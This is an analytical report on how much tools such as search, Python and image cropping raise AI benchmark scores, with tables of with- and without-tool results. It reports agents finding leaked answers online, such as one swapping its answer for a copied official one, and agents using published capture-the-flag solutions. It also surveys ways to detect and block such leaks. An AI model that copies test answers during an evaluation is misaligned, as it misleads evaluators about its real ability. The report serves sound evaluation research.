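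### Pairs from 2025 and 2026

By 2026 developers commonly published scores both with and without tools. The table below gives both for the full exam, including the questions with images. The scores for o3 are those used above. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 come from Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with its rivals.

The rows with an asterisk combine scores from two public trackers. The higher score comes from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which copies scores from developers' announcements. The lower score comes from There's An AI For That, a directory that lists results on the exam by Phan and colleagues but does not always make clear whether a model had tools. The directory's scores for these three models are probably without tools, because they are well below Zoom's and its score for Gemini 3.1 Pro matches the no-tools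 score in Anthropic's comparison.

| Model | Date | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Tool gain (points) | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
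| Muse Spark* | April 2026 | 42.8 | 50.4 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7* | April 2026 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5* | April 2026 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18.4 |

Tools helped all of these models, and they helped the 2026 models more than they helped o3. That is good evidence that the gain is real and didn't come from one company's way of running the test. But none of the models even doubled its score, while the launch table might have led a reader to expect a browser and Python to triple it.

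Scores without tools have risen much more than the gain from tools. They rose 36 points in the year between o3 and Mythos Preview, or about three points a month. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0 percent without tools in February 2026, far above the 26.6 percent that deep research had reached with a browser and Python a year earlier. Within two months, Anthropic's Mythos Preview without tools (56.8 percent) had passed Opus 4.6 with them (53.1 percent). At three points a month, the tool gains of 2026 were equal to roughly two to four months of model improvement. This estimate is rough because the monthly rate comes from models made by different companies.

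Models that score higher without tools usually gain fewer points from them. The gain was 13.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 7.9 for Mythos Preview. As a share of the questions each model missed without tools, the gain fell much less, from 21.8 to 18.3 percent, so most of the drop in points came from Mythos Preview having fewer questions left to answer.

Several well-known models are missing because this comparison needs a score with tools and one without. Zoom lists 38.6 percent for Grok 4, 41.6 for ChatGPT agent, 35.2 for GPT-5 and 45.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, all with tools. These scores show how quickly agents improved after deep research, but not how much of that improvement came from their tools.

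Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports two scores for Claude Opus 4.5, one with reasoning but no tools and one with tools but no reasoning. Because both conditions changed between the runs, the difference between the scores doesn't show how much the tools helped.

The highest recent score also has no matching score without tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, another tracker, lists 70.0 percent with tools for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September, isn't in the table either. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, emphasizes the model's results in mathematics, browsing and computer use.

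DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has the largest gain on that tracker, rising 17.3 points from 42.7 to 60.0 percent, a recovered share of 30 percent. A smaller DeepSeek model rose from 37.8 to 51.5 percent. LLM Reference notes that DeepSeek does not specify which tools the models had. Zoom marks agents whose developers mention filtering out leaked answers, and it does not mark the earlier V4-Pro. Without knowing what the model could open, it is impossible to tell whether the 17 points came from unusually good research or from pages that discuss the exam, a problem the next section covers.

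Scores on the full exam also can't be compared with scores on its text-only part. The full set has 2,500 questions and the text-only subset has 2,158. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's model that uses more computation, scored 44.4 percent on the full set and 50.7 percent on the text-only subset, both times with tools. That 6.3-point difference is larger than o3's gain from a browser and Python together, so comparing scores across the two sets could make a difference in questions look like a gain from tools.

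### More tools usually means more computation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two runs of its exam test, one in which the model could only reason and one in which it could also search the web, fetch pages, run code and call its tools from within that code. Whenever the model's working text reached 50,000 tokens, the system condensed it into a summary and the model continued from there, up to a total of 3 million tokens (roughly 2 million words).

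Anthropic mentions the summaries and the 3-million-token limit only for the run with tools. Part of the 13.1-point gain may therefore come from letting the model work for longer. Reasoning models tend to improve when they can think for longer, even without a browser, as OpenAI observed with o3. Researchers could test this with a control run in which the model has no tools but can summarise its reasoning and continue to the same limit. If it scored 45 percent, only about 8 of the 13 points would be due to the tools.

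However, separating the effect of tools from the effect of extra computation may be somewhat artificial. A model with nothing new to read could spend a third million tokens going over the same ideas, in which case tools are what make the extra computation worthwhile. A company deciding what to build would still want to know the two effects separately, because it can extend a reasoning run without a search engine.

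The limits also vary between models. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 57.4 percent on the exam with tools and a limit of 1 million tokens, a third of Opus 4.6's limit. OpenAI describes o3 as typically answering in under a minute. The recovered share may have risen from 5.7 percent for o3 to around 20 percent for some 2026 models because the newer models are better at research, had far more time, or both.

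### Code without a search engine

Most of these comparisons enable search and code together, which makes it harder to choose between explanations for a gain. A search engine brings in outside information. Python only carries out calculations the model has written, so a gain from Python alone cannot come from an answer someone posted online.

Mathematics competitions offer the simplest comparison. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.77 percent on the 2025 exam without tools and 100 percent with Python. Python added 7.2 points, which is everything the model had missed without tools, so the recovered share is 100 percent. Anthropic suspects that some of the problems were in the model's training data, which would inflate the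 score without tools and make Python look less useful than it was.

OpenAI reports that, with Python, o3 scored 98.4 percent and o4-mini 99.5 percent on the same contest. It warns against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier. For example, a problem may ask how many numbers below a thousand have some property. A student has to find a pattern, but a program can check every number in an instant, so a model that runs one gets a higher score by solving a different and less interesting problem.

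Python still does arithmetic more reliably than the model, but it can now add almost nothing to scores on the AIME. Three months after Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79 percent without tools, though the same worry about contamination applies.

A worked example from the launch of o3 shows how the work is divided between the model and its tools. OpenAI asked the model to find a polynomial of degree 19 (one whose highest power is x to the 19th) that meets several conditions, and to give its value when x is 19. One condition concerns the curve of points (x, y) where the polynomial has the same value at x as at y. That curve must split into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines.

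o3 recognised that a known family called the Dickson polynomials has this property. Each member follows from the two before it:

D₀ = 2, D₁ = x, Dₙ = x · Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ₋₂

With x = 19 the sequence begins 2, 19, 359, 6,802, and the model needed D₁₉. It wrote a short Python function that applies the rule repeatedly, and got back 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179. A person could do the 18 multiplications by hand, but a language model working without code could easily get one of the 25 digits wrong.

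The hard part was thinking of Dickson polynomials, and the model did that in its reasoning before it ran any code. It then used Python for the last step. This fits the view that tools let models use ability they already have. OpenAI printed o1's attempt, made without tools, next to this one. o1 considered the Chebyshev polynomials, which become Dickson polynomials after rescaling, but then moved on to a different polynomial. So once again the better result came from a different model as well as an added tool. Python could not have given o1 the idea it missed, and that idea seems to have mattered more than the arithmetic.

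The clearest evidence that tools can release ability a model already has comes from an even simpler tool. Anthropic gave its models a function that crops an image, so that they could look at one part of a chart more closely. Although cropping adds no information to the image, Anthropic found that it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 58.0 to 78.3 percent on FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers. That is a gain equal to nearly half of the questions the model had missed, and it put the model above the human experts' 77 percent. The score also rose from 68.5 to 77.4 percent on CharXiv, which asks about charts from scientific papers, and from 73.9 to 77.3 percent on MMMU-Pro, which asks college-level questions with images.

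Both runs used the same reasoning settings. The test without the tool underestimated what the model could work out from a figure, much as Aschenbrenner had argued. This comparison is stronger evidence for his view than anything in the deep research launch.

But the gain depended on which model used the tool. With the same cropping function, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 56.6 to 69.4 percent on FigQA, a gain of 12.8 points, compared with 20.3 for its successor. On CharXiv, it gained only 3.0 points, compared with 8.9. The two models scored similarly without the tool, so the newer one had mainly become better at deciding where to look.

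FigQA also shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. In the earlier system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 54.9 percent without tools or reasoning and 69.2 percent with both. The 14.3-point difference therefore combines the effects of tools and reasoning. The later card reports 56.6 percent for the same model with reasoning but no tool, so reasoning probably accounts for about 2 of those points and cropping for the rest. Attributing the whole gain to the tool would have been only a small error, but nobody could have known that without the third score.

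### Where browsing added little

The *Deep Research System Card* reports tests that OpenAI ran in February 2025 on deep research with and without browsing, covering a range of dangerous or advanced abilities. Many of these runs changed only the browsing, whereas the exam results combine the effects of search and code. The runs are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the original product.

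On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in software projects, OpenAI reports a score of 68 percent both with and without browsing. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions, deep research earned at least a bronze medal in 11 percent either way. Browsing didn't improve the agent's results on a group of long tasks in a computer terminal. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, browsing made little difference overall, though the score for writing code was slightly lower with it. The agent also did slightly worse with browsing on coding questions from OpenAI's own job interviews.

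These tests measured what browsing adds for an agent that can already run code, so they don't show that tools are useless for programming. In both SWE-bench runs the model could edit files and debug its changes, and in both MLE-bench runs it had a computer on which to train models. A programmer who can't run code is at a disadvantage that reading can't make up for, but to measure what running code adds, OpenAI would have needed a third run with neither browsing nor code execution.

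The source of deep research's improvement over o1 is only partly clear. Web access can't explain its gains on three coding tests. On SWE-bench, deep research beat o1 by 20 points with or without browsing. On the coding part of SWE-Lancer, its score without browsing was nearly three times o1's. On a test of reproducing changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's own code, it beat o1 by 30 points with browsing switched off for security reasons. But o1 ran SWE-bench in a simpler scaffold, while deep research used one designed for editing and debugging, so the 20-point gain may not come entirely from a better model.

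Using tools more does not necessarily help either. A year later, Anthropic added an instruction to SWE-bench for Claude Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write tests before starting. The score rose from 80.8 to 81.4 percent.

The biology results varied more. For one test, OpenAI inserted serious errors into published laboratory protocols, described the failed experiment that would result, and asked the model how to fix the procedure. Deep research scored 28 percent with browsing and 27 percent without, a difference of about one question out of 108. The difference was 2 points on BioLP-Bench, another test about laboratory protocols, and 3 points on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where the agent already scored close to 90 percent without browsing.

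Two unpublished sets, whose answers the agent could not have found online, went somewhat better. Browsing added 4 points on questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists seldom write down. It also raised scores on 350 virology questions about experiments that had gone wrong. OpenAI attributes that improvement to useful information the model found on the web. (Scores on hacking exercises rose too, but mostly because the agent found published solutions.)

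Browsing can help most when the answer depends on a written fact the model doesn't know, which explains much of the pattern. An agent repairing a program usually already has the code, a description of the fault and the error messages. It lacks the right diagnosis, which is unlikely to be on any web page. For common textbook biology, the model has already learned the facts in training.

On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about individuals, deep research answered 86 percent of questions correctly, while o1 without a browser answered 55 percent. Because the models differ, the gap can't be credited to browsing alone. But the 31-point difference is far larger than any gain from browsing on programming or protocols, and better reasoning seems unlikely to help a model recall where a minor politician went to school.

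The protocol questions fit this account less well. OpenAI built them from published protocols, so an agent could in principle find the original, compare the two versions and spot the error. The agent also had plenty of room to improve, since the median expert scored 42 percent, yet it gained almost nothing from tools. It may have rarely searched, seldom found the right protocol, or found it and failed to see which difference mattered. A small gain from tools may therefore mean either that search can't help with the question or that the agent failed to find or use a fact it lacked.

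OpenAI's confidence intervals cover variation between repeated attempts at the same questions, but not variation due to which questions a small test happens to include. OpenAI also tested a research-only version of the model that lacked the final safety training. On several tests, it adjusted that version's settings to improve the results without browsing, but did not do the same for the runs with browsing. The scores above are therefore from the released version, for which OpenAI made no such adjustments to either set of runs.

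### A frozen copy of the web

The live web keeps changing, so an agent tested on it in March and again in September takes two different tests. OpenAI also cautions that outsiders who test o3 through the company's API may not reproduce its browsing scores, because the API uses a different search engine from ChatGPT.

FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, dealt with this by having agents search a large frozen collection of web pages instead of the live web. Its benchmark, Deep Research Bench, was published in 2025 and has 89 research tasks in eight categories, with answers that skilled people worked out beforehand. FutureSearch checked that agents performed about as well on the stored pages as they did online, which matters because a collection that lacked the useful pages would make every tool look weak.

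FutureSearch also ran models on the tasks without tools. These models judged whether claims were true almost as well as the agents that could search, evidently because they had learned enough general knowledge in training to tell plausible claims from implausible ones. They fell far behind on tasks that required deriving a number from several sources or collecting evidence. OpenAI's results show much the same split, although FutureSearch's tasks are closer to what people ask of a research agent.

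How much a model gains from tools varies with the task. Search hardly helps with fact-checking, but collecting figures depends almost entirely on it. An average gain over eight categories is therefore affected by how many tasks of each kind the designers included.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean comparison would test one version of one model with and without tools, keeping the questions, instructions, amount of reasoning and grader the same. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark the exam answers of Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 to mark those of Mythos Preview, while Meta used o3-mini for a later version of Muse Spark. Most exam answers are short, so graders should usually agree, but a gain of a few points could depend on how generously each one marks nearly correct answers.

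The model would then take the test four times: with no tools, with code only, with search only, and with both. If code alone added 5 points and search alone added 6, but the two together added 15, the extra 4 points would come from the combination, for instance from finding a table and then calculating with it. A single pair of runs can't isolate this effect. OpenAI's programming tests compare a run with only code to a run with both tools, while most of the exam pairs in the table compare a run with no tools to a run with both. Neither comparison includes a run with only search.

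All four runs would have the same limit on tokens, and the model without tools could summarise its work and keep going. The runs with search would use a frozen collection of pages, from which the testers had removed copies of the questions and their answers. Each model would attempt every question several times.

Testers could add a condition in which they give the model the page with the information it needs but don't let it search. If the model answers correctly with the page but fails when it has to find the page itself, the problem is search. If it fails even with the page, a better search engine won't help. Running this test on OpenAI's protocol questions would show whether deep research gained only one point because it never found the original protocols or because it couldn't use them.

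## Scores raised by answers found online

Most well-known AI tests have public questions, and usually public answers, so that anyone can run a model on them. People copy these to dataset sites, forums and study guides, and an agent with a browser can open one of those copies during the test.

Contamination means that a score is too high because the model was exposed to the test's answers. Developers have long tried to prevent it by removing known tests from the training data, but an agent that can browse can still find the answers online. OpenAI concluded in its system card that an agent like deep research needs tests whose solutions are not on the public internet.

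An agent can find a benchmark's answers online without trying to cheat. It often starts by searching for distinctive phrases from the question, and a page that reproduces the question will be among the best matches. If the page also gives the answer, opening it puts the answer in the agent's context.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a run in which Perplexity's research agent worked out a wrong answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent then found a copy of the exam, compared its answer with the official one, and gave the official one instead. It got the question right only because it found the copy.

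### Hacking exercises with published solutions

OpenAI's system card contains the most detailed analysis of how such pages affected the original deep research. It covers capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants must recover a secret piece of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable computer system. OpenAI used more than 100 exercises that were already public, which its in-house expert sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. For many of them, past contestants had published explanations of how they found the flag.

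The agent attempted each exercise 16 times with browsing and 16 times without. OpenAI checked that every exercise could be solved offline and downloaded the necessary software in advance.

OpenAI first reported pass@12, or success in at least one of 12 attempts. It then looked for attempts in which the agent had found hints or solutions online, removed those attempts and recalculated the single-attempt score.

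| Level | 12 attempts, no browsing (%) | 12 attempts, browsing (%) | Single attempt, browsing (%) | Single attempt, browsing, after removals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82 | 92 | 62.9 | 59.1 |
| Collegiate | 55 | 91 | 56.8 | 39 |
| Professional | 47 | 70 | 29.6 | 17.7 |

The first two columns show that the agent scored much higher at hacking with a browser, especially at the collegiate level, but OpenAI concluded that the gain came mainly from contamination. After the removals, the agent's scores with browsing were within the margin of error of its scores without it.

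The removals lowered the high-school score by about 6 percent, the collegiate score by 31 percent and the professional score by 40 percent. Write-ups probably helped more on the harder exercises because the agent could already solve many of the easier ones. Pass@12 also overstates the problem for a single attempt, since only one of the 12 attempts has to find a write-up.

Removing attempts is an imperfect correction. The corrected scores are too high if the agent mostly looked for write-ups when it was stuck, since the remaining attempts were the easier ones, and too low if the exercises with write-ups were mostly famous and fairly easy. OpenAI also had to judge borderline cases, such as an agent that came across part of a write-up without searching for the solution. It did not count write-ups of other exercises as contamination, since a person would reasonably learn from those too. Browsing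 could also have a real benefit that is smaller than the margin of error.

Even without browsing, deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the collegiate exercises, so browsing doesn't explain its lead, as it didn't on the coding tests. However, o1 had taken a slightly older version of the exercises.

### Questions nobody had published

Leaked answers can't explain a gain on questions that have never been online, such as the virology and tacit-knowledge sets in the previous section. The released agent scored 55 percent on the virology questions with browsing. OpenAI says browsing helped because the agent found useful information.

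OpenAI gives the agent's scores on the tacit-knowledge set "with and without browsing" as 68 and 72 percent, which would mean that browsing lowered the score by 4 points. But OpenAI then says that browsing raised it by 4 points. It probably printed the two scores in the wrong order, though the sentence about the gain is the only evidence for the direction of the effect.

On 97 multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's job interviews, browsing added 2 points, or about two questions. OpenAI treats this set as uncontaminated but admits that some questions may have leaked. It also had an outside specialist write two sets on nuclear topics. The agent with browsing beat o1 by 3 points on the larger set, but they are different models, so the gap doesn't show how much browsing added.

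The results on the unpublished sets are therefore evidence that browsing helps modestly. They also make the hacking result more convincing, because the same agent with the same browser gained far more on exercises with published solutions than on the unpublished sets for which OpenAI reports gains.

Publishing the answers doesn't always inflate a score. OpenAI classed SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and BioLP-Bench as contaminated because they were public, yet browsing added at most 2 points on any of them. OpenAI took this as a sign that the agent wasn't finding solutions. That is reasonable, though the result would be the same if the agent gained a few points from solutions it found and lost as many to distracting pages.

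### How often agents find the answers

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity agents: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because it let them block particular sites and limit searches by date. They used Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

The researchers recorded every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source's address belonged to a copy of the test on Hugging Face. On the exam, each agent retrieved a copy for 80 to 86 of about 2,500 questions, or roughly 3.4 percent. The rate was about 1 percent for SimpleQA and between 1.9 and 4.2 percent for GPQA.

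Sonar Deep Research's accuracy was 20 points higher on the flagged exam questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro's was more than 10 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. If that means percentage points, the copies added about 13 correct answers out of 2,500 questions, or half a point on the whole exam.

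Half a point matters for rankings, and Han and colleagues note that o3 led o4-mini on the exam by only 2.2 points. But half a point is a small part of what search added. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high with search as without it, a larger relative gain than in any of the developers' own comparisons.

The half-point estimate could be too low, because checking only for Hugging Face addresses misses copies on blogs, in papers and on other dataset sites. To test the effect of those copies, Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages dated before each test's release, when no copies of the finished test were available. Scores on the exam fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above the scores without search.

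This is the best evidence that most of what search added on the exam did not come from leaked answers. It isn't conclusive, because Perplexity's filter relies on dates in its page records and may let undated pages through. Leaks also don't explain the whole drop, since some pages published after the release would have been legitimate, useful sources.

The 3.4 percent figure may not apply to other companies' agents either. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that those companies' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews, a limitation that a software update could remove.

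Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face. They mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, because its logs show every search and every page. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba. They gave the agent six sets of medical questions and used a DeepSeek model to judge whether the pages the agent read revealed the answers.

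The agent found answers online far more often for older tests. It found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams and has been online for years, but to only three of 149 biomedical questions (2%) from Humanity's Last Exam.

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can raise scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on the exam questions. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8 percent) and its score on the 77 questions for which its search results contained no suspicious links (20.8 percent). But a suspicious link may be only an address on a site that hosts datasets, and their analysis found that such links alone did not reliably make a correct answer more likely.

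Counting only the leaked answers gives a smaller effect. The agent correctly answered all three questions whose answers had leaked, so the leaks added 2 percentage points to its score if it would otherwise have missed them all. Search as a whole raised the score from 15.4 to 24.8 percent, or from 23 correct answers to 37. At most three of those 14 extra correct answers came from leaks that the DeepSeek model caught.

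Finding a leaked answer often makes no difference to the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research was tested on 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on American medical licensing exams, and for 60 of them it opened pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without, so the leaked answers could have added only about 2 points.

### Defences and their limits

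The simplest defence is to block sites that contain the answers. OpenAI mentioned only in a footnote that it had blocked sites with leaked GAIA answers, and did not say how many sites it blocked or what the agent would have scored without the blocks. The agent's single-attempt score beat the previous record by 3.7 points, so a few copies of the answers on sites OpenAI missed could have accounted for much of the lead.

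A blocklist covers only the copies that testers know about. Testers can block a whole site instead, but Hugging Face and GitHub also have documentation and research code that an agent might legitimately need.

The organisers of a test can also restrict access to it. Hugging Face users have to request access to Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, but Han and colleagues found copies that other people had uploaded without that restriction. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that organisers put in a dataset so that developers can find it and keep it out of training data. A canary string wouldn't stop a browsing agent unless the search tool checked for it.

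Testers can also have another model review the agent's transcripts, as OpenAI did for o3. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 and later improved its detector, which then found cases the first version had missed. Three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam lowered the score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 percent. Three more in the best single-agent run on BrowseComp lowered that score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

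These corrections are tiny, but they count only the cases that the first detector missed, not all the leaks that Anthropic found. A reviewer can also miss cases. When Wang and colleagues compared their DeepSeek reviewer with human judgments on one set of medical questions, it caught 83 percent of the leaks, with no false alarms. Outsiders usually can't review commercial agents this way, because these agents show users a summary and some links but not every search and page.

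Marking every suspicious answer wrong can lower a score too much. When Anthropic ran several copies of Opus 4.6 together on BrowseComp, the new detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system still got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score nearly four times as much as the rerun did. But the rerun gave the system a second try, and it may have got lucky on some questions.

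When the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam settled on the final 2,500 questions in April 2025, they removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. To identify them, they looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, then checked each one by hand. Phan and colleagues report that models scored about the same on the new version. Because this removed some of the questions on which search helped most, the final exam may slightly understate how much a browser helps. Models with search may also still find copies of the exam posted online later.

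Private questions avoid most of these problems. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, says that Humanity's Last Exam also has a set of questions that the organisers have never released. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and an agent taking the test sends parts of them to a search engine. Han and colleagues warn that publishing the agent's logs may also reveal the questions.

Testers can also replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents, as FutureSearch did, and remove copies of the test from it. They still need to check the documents for each test, because a collection that is clean for one test can contain most of the answers to another. Valyu, another commercial research agent, appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when Valyu was tested on MedQA, but they found leaks for 78 percent of the questions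 on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

### How much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam could be leaks

The effect of leaks on a score depends on how many questions leaked and how much each leak helped:

inflation = share of questions with leaked answers × rise in accuracy on those questions

With the figures from Han and colleagues, the inflation is 3.4 percent × 15 points, or about 0.5 points. In the worst case, where the agent gets every leaked question right with the leak and every one wrong without it, the inflation would be 3.4 points.

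Subtracting 0.5 points hardly changes the gains from tools in the previous section. OpenAI's o3 would have gained 4.1 points instead of 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have gained 12.5 instead of 13.0, the figure after Anthropic's correction. In the worst case, o3 would have gained only 1.2 points, but Opus 4.6 would still have gained 9.6 and Mythos Preview 4.5.

These deductions are probably too large for o3 and Opus 4.6, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already marked some leaked answers wrong. But the 3.4 percent figure excludes copies on other sites. Leaks could explain the whole gain of Opus 4.6 only if the model found leaked answers to at least 325 questions it would otherwise have missed, and Anthropic's reviewers overlooked all of them. Nobody has found a leak rate close to that on this exam.

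DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813's 17.3-point gain would require even more leaks, at least 430. Nobody has published a leak rate for that model, so its gain is harder to trust.

Besides leaks, sceptics argue that an agent may find a page, unconnected with the exam, where someone has already solved the problem. Search gave Tongyi DeepResearch 14 extra correct answers, at least 11 of which did not come from leaks that the reviewer caught. The agent may have worked out some of those by reasoning from scattered facts and simply copied others.

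Testers could estimate how much leaks matter by running the same model on the public and private questions, with and without tools, and comparing how much tools raise each score. If tools added 13 points on the public questions and 12 on the private ones, leaks could explain only about one point of the public gain. If tools added only 5 points on the private questions, leaks could explain about eight. Because this test compares gains rather than scores, the private questions could be somewhat harder without spoiling the result, as long as search was equally useful for both sets.

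The private set would have to be large. Suppose it had 500 questions, and tools corrected the model's answers to 18 percent of them but turned correct answers into wrong ones on another 5 percent. The measured gain would be 13 points, plus or minus about 4 points due to chance. That is precise enough to reveal that a gain came mostly from leaks, but not to measure an effect of half a point.

To find out how much the model still had to work out, a reviewer would also have to read the runs on the private questions and check whether the agent copied each correct answer from a page or derived it from what it had read.

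## Access to tools or training in their use

Leaked answers explain only a small part of what agents gain from a browser, so most of the gain depends on how well they search. A developer can improve an agent's searching by putting an existing model in a better scaffold and giving it more time, or by training the model on research tasks, as OpenAI did for deep research. Scaffolds cost much less than training, so the larger their share of the gain, the stronger the case that existing models have abilities that inexpensive additions can bring out.

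### How OpenAI trained deep research

OpenAI created new sets of browsing tasks for the training. Some had a known answer. Others were open-ended, such as a request for a report, and came with a rubric, which is a list of what a good response should contain. The training then repeated three steps:

1. The model received a task, a browser and a Python tool, and worked until it gave a response. It chose its own searches, decided which pages to open and decided when to stop.
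2. A second model, which reasoned step by step before giving a grade, compared the response with the known answer or the rubric.
3. Software adjusted the first model so that the choices it had made in well-graded attempts became more likely.

OpenAI says it used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, but its launch page and system card do not explain how grades became adjustments. One common method is GRPO, which *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, includes in its comparisons. In GRPO the model attempts the same task several times, and the software scores each attempt against the others:

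advantage = grade of this attempt − average grade of all attempts at the task

Suppose a right answer gets a grade of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the model answers a question correctly in two of eight attempts. The average grade is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its grade minus that average, so it is 0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. (Most versions also divide by the spread of the grades.) The software then makes every choice in the two right attempts a little more likely and every choice in the other six a little less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The tasks therefore have to be hard, but the model must be able to solve them some of the time.

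This kind of grading doesn't score individual searches. A successful attempt may include three useless searches before a good one, and the software reinforces all four. Over thousands of attempts, useless searches also appear in failures, so their effect mostly cancels out, while habits that lead to right answers are strengthened. The method can also reinforce bad habits, because an attempt that takes the right answer from an unreliable page gets full marks.

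### Persistence, backtracking and choice of sources

A model instructed to keep searching may not do so. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models the same search tool and instructed nearly all of them to use it. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged less than one search per question, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 averaged more than 20.

Raising the limit on tool calls doesn't help much either. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) raised the limit for the open model Qwen3-2507 from 15 to 50. The model made only slightly more calls, and its score fell.

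Reinforcement learning on whole attempts discourages giving up and encourages backtracking, because a model that stops too early on a hard question gets no credit. Choosing sources carefully is harder to learn this way, because a poor source lowers the model's reward only if it leads to a wrong answer or the rubric penalises it. OpenAI's product still had trouble with this at launch.

A search agent also has to recognize when its answer isn't good enough. Chen and colleagues asked the models how confident they were and compared this with how often they were right. With a good search tool, the average mismatch was 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 17 for o3, but 55 for GPT-4.1 and 60 for Qwen3-32B. A model that is confident in a wrong answer may stop searching too soon. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will keep searching. Claude Opus 4 had a mismatch of only 13 points,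 yet it searched about 10 times per question, less than half as often as GPT-5.

Some of these habits appear without any training in browsing. In *SciMaster*, Chai, Tang and colleagues (2025) built an agent called X-Master from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model they describe as "inherently non-agentic". In one of their examples, the agent had to find the radius of the smallest circle that holds fourteen circles of radius one. It searched and tried to open a specialist page at the University of Magdeburg, but got nothing from it. It then found 4.328 on Wikipedia, tried two more sites as a check and answered.

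In this example the agent backtracks, trying another route after a step fails, but the researchers picked the example and it doesn't show how often the agent recovers. DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and code, and the backtracking may carry over from that training to the web.

### How far untrained models get

DeepSeek-R1 didn't reliably follow ordinary instructions to use tools, so Chai and colleagues inserted sentences at the start of its reasoning, written as if they were the model's own thoughts. One began "I can answer this query effectively". Whenever the model wrote a block of code, the scaffold ran it and pasted in the result. The code could call a search tool or a page reader.

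A larger system called X-Masters runs this agent 16 times per question. Five copies answer independently, and five critics each correct one answer. Five rewriters then read all the corrected answers and write new ones, and a selector picks the best. The researchers measured the score on Humanity's Last Exam after each stage:

| Stage | Score (%) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 without tools | 17.7 | |
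| With search and code | 21.1 | 3.4 |
| With critics | 25.0 | 3.9 |
| With rewriters | 30.6 | 5.6 |
| With a selector | 32.1 | 1.5 |

The system raised the model's score by 14.4 points, nearly doubling it, without any new training. The tools added only 3.4 of those points. The other 11 came from having the same model work on the question repeatedly, through parallel attempts and rewriting. Both were necessary for the full gain, since a single attempt with rewriting scored 25.5 percent and parallel attempts without rewriting scored 25.0 percent.

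X-Masters set a record in July 2025 by scoring 32.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, 5.5 points above OpenAI's deep research. The lead is less certain than it looks, because X-Masters was tested only on the text questions and deep research was tested on the whole exam. Grok 4 Heavy scored 6.3 points higher on the text questions than on the whole exam.

The base model had also improved. Without tools, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.4 percent on text questions in OpenAI's launch table. The May 2025 version that X-Masters used scored 17.7 percent. That gain of about 8 points is more than twice what search and code then added.

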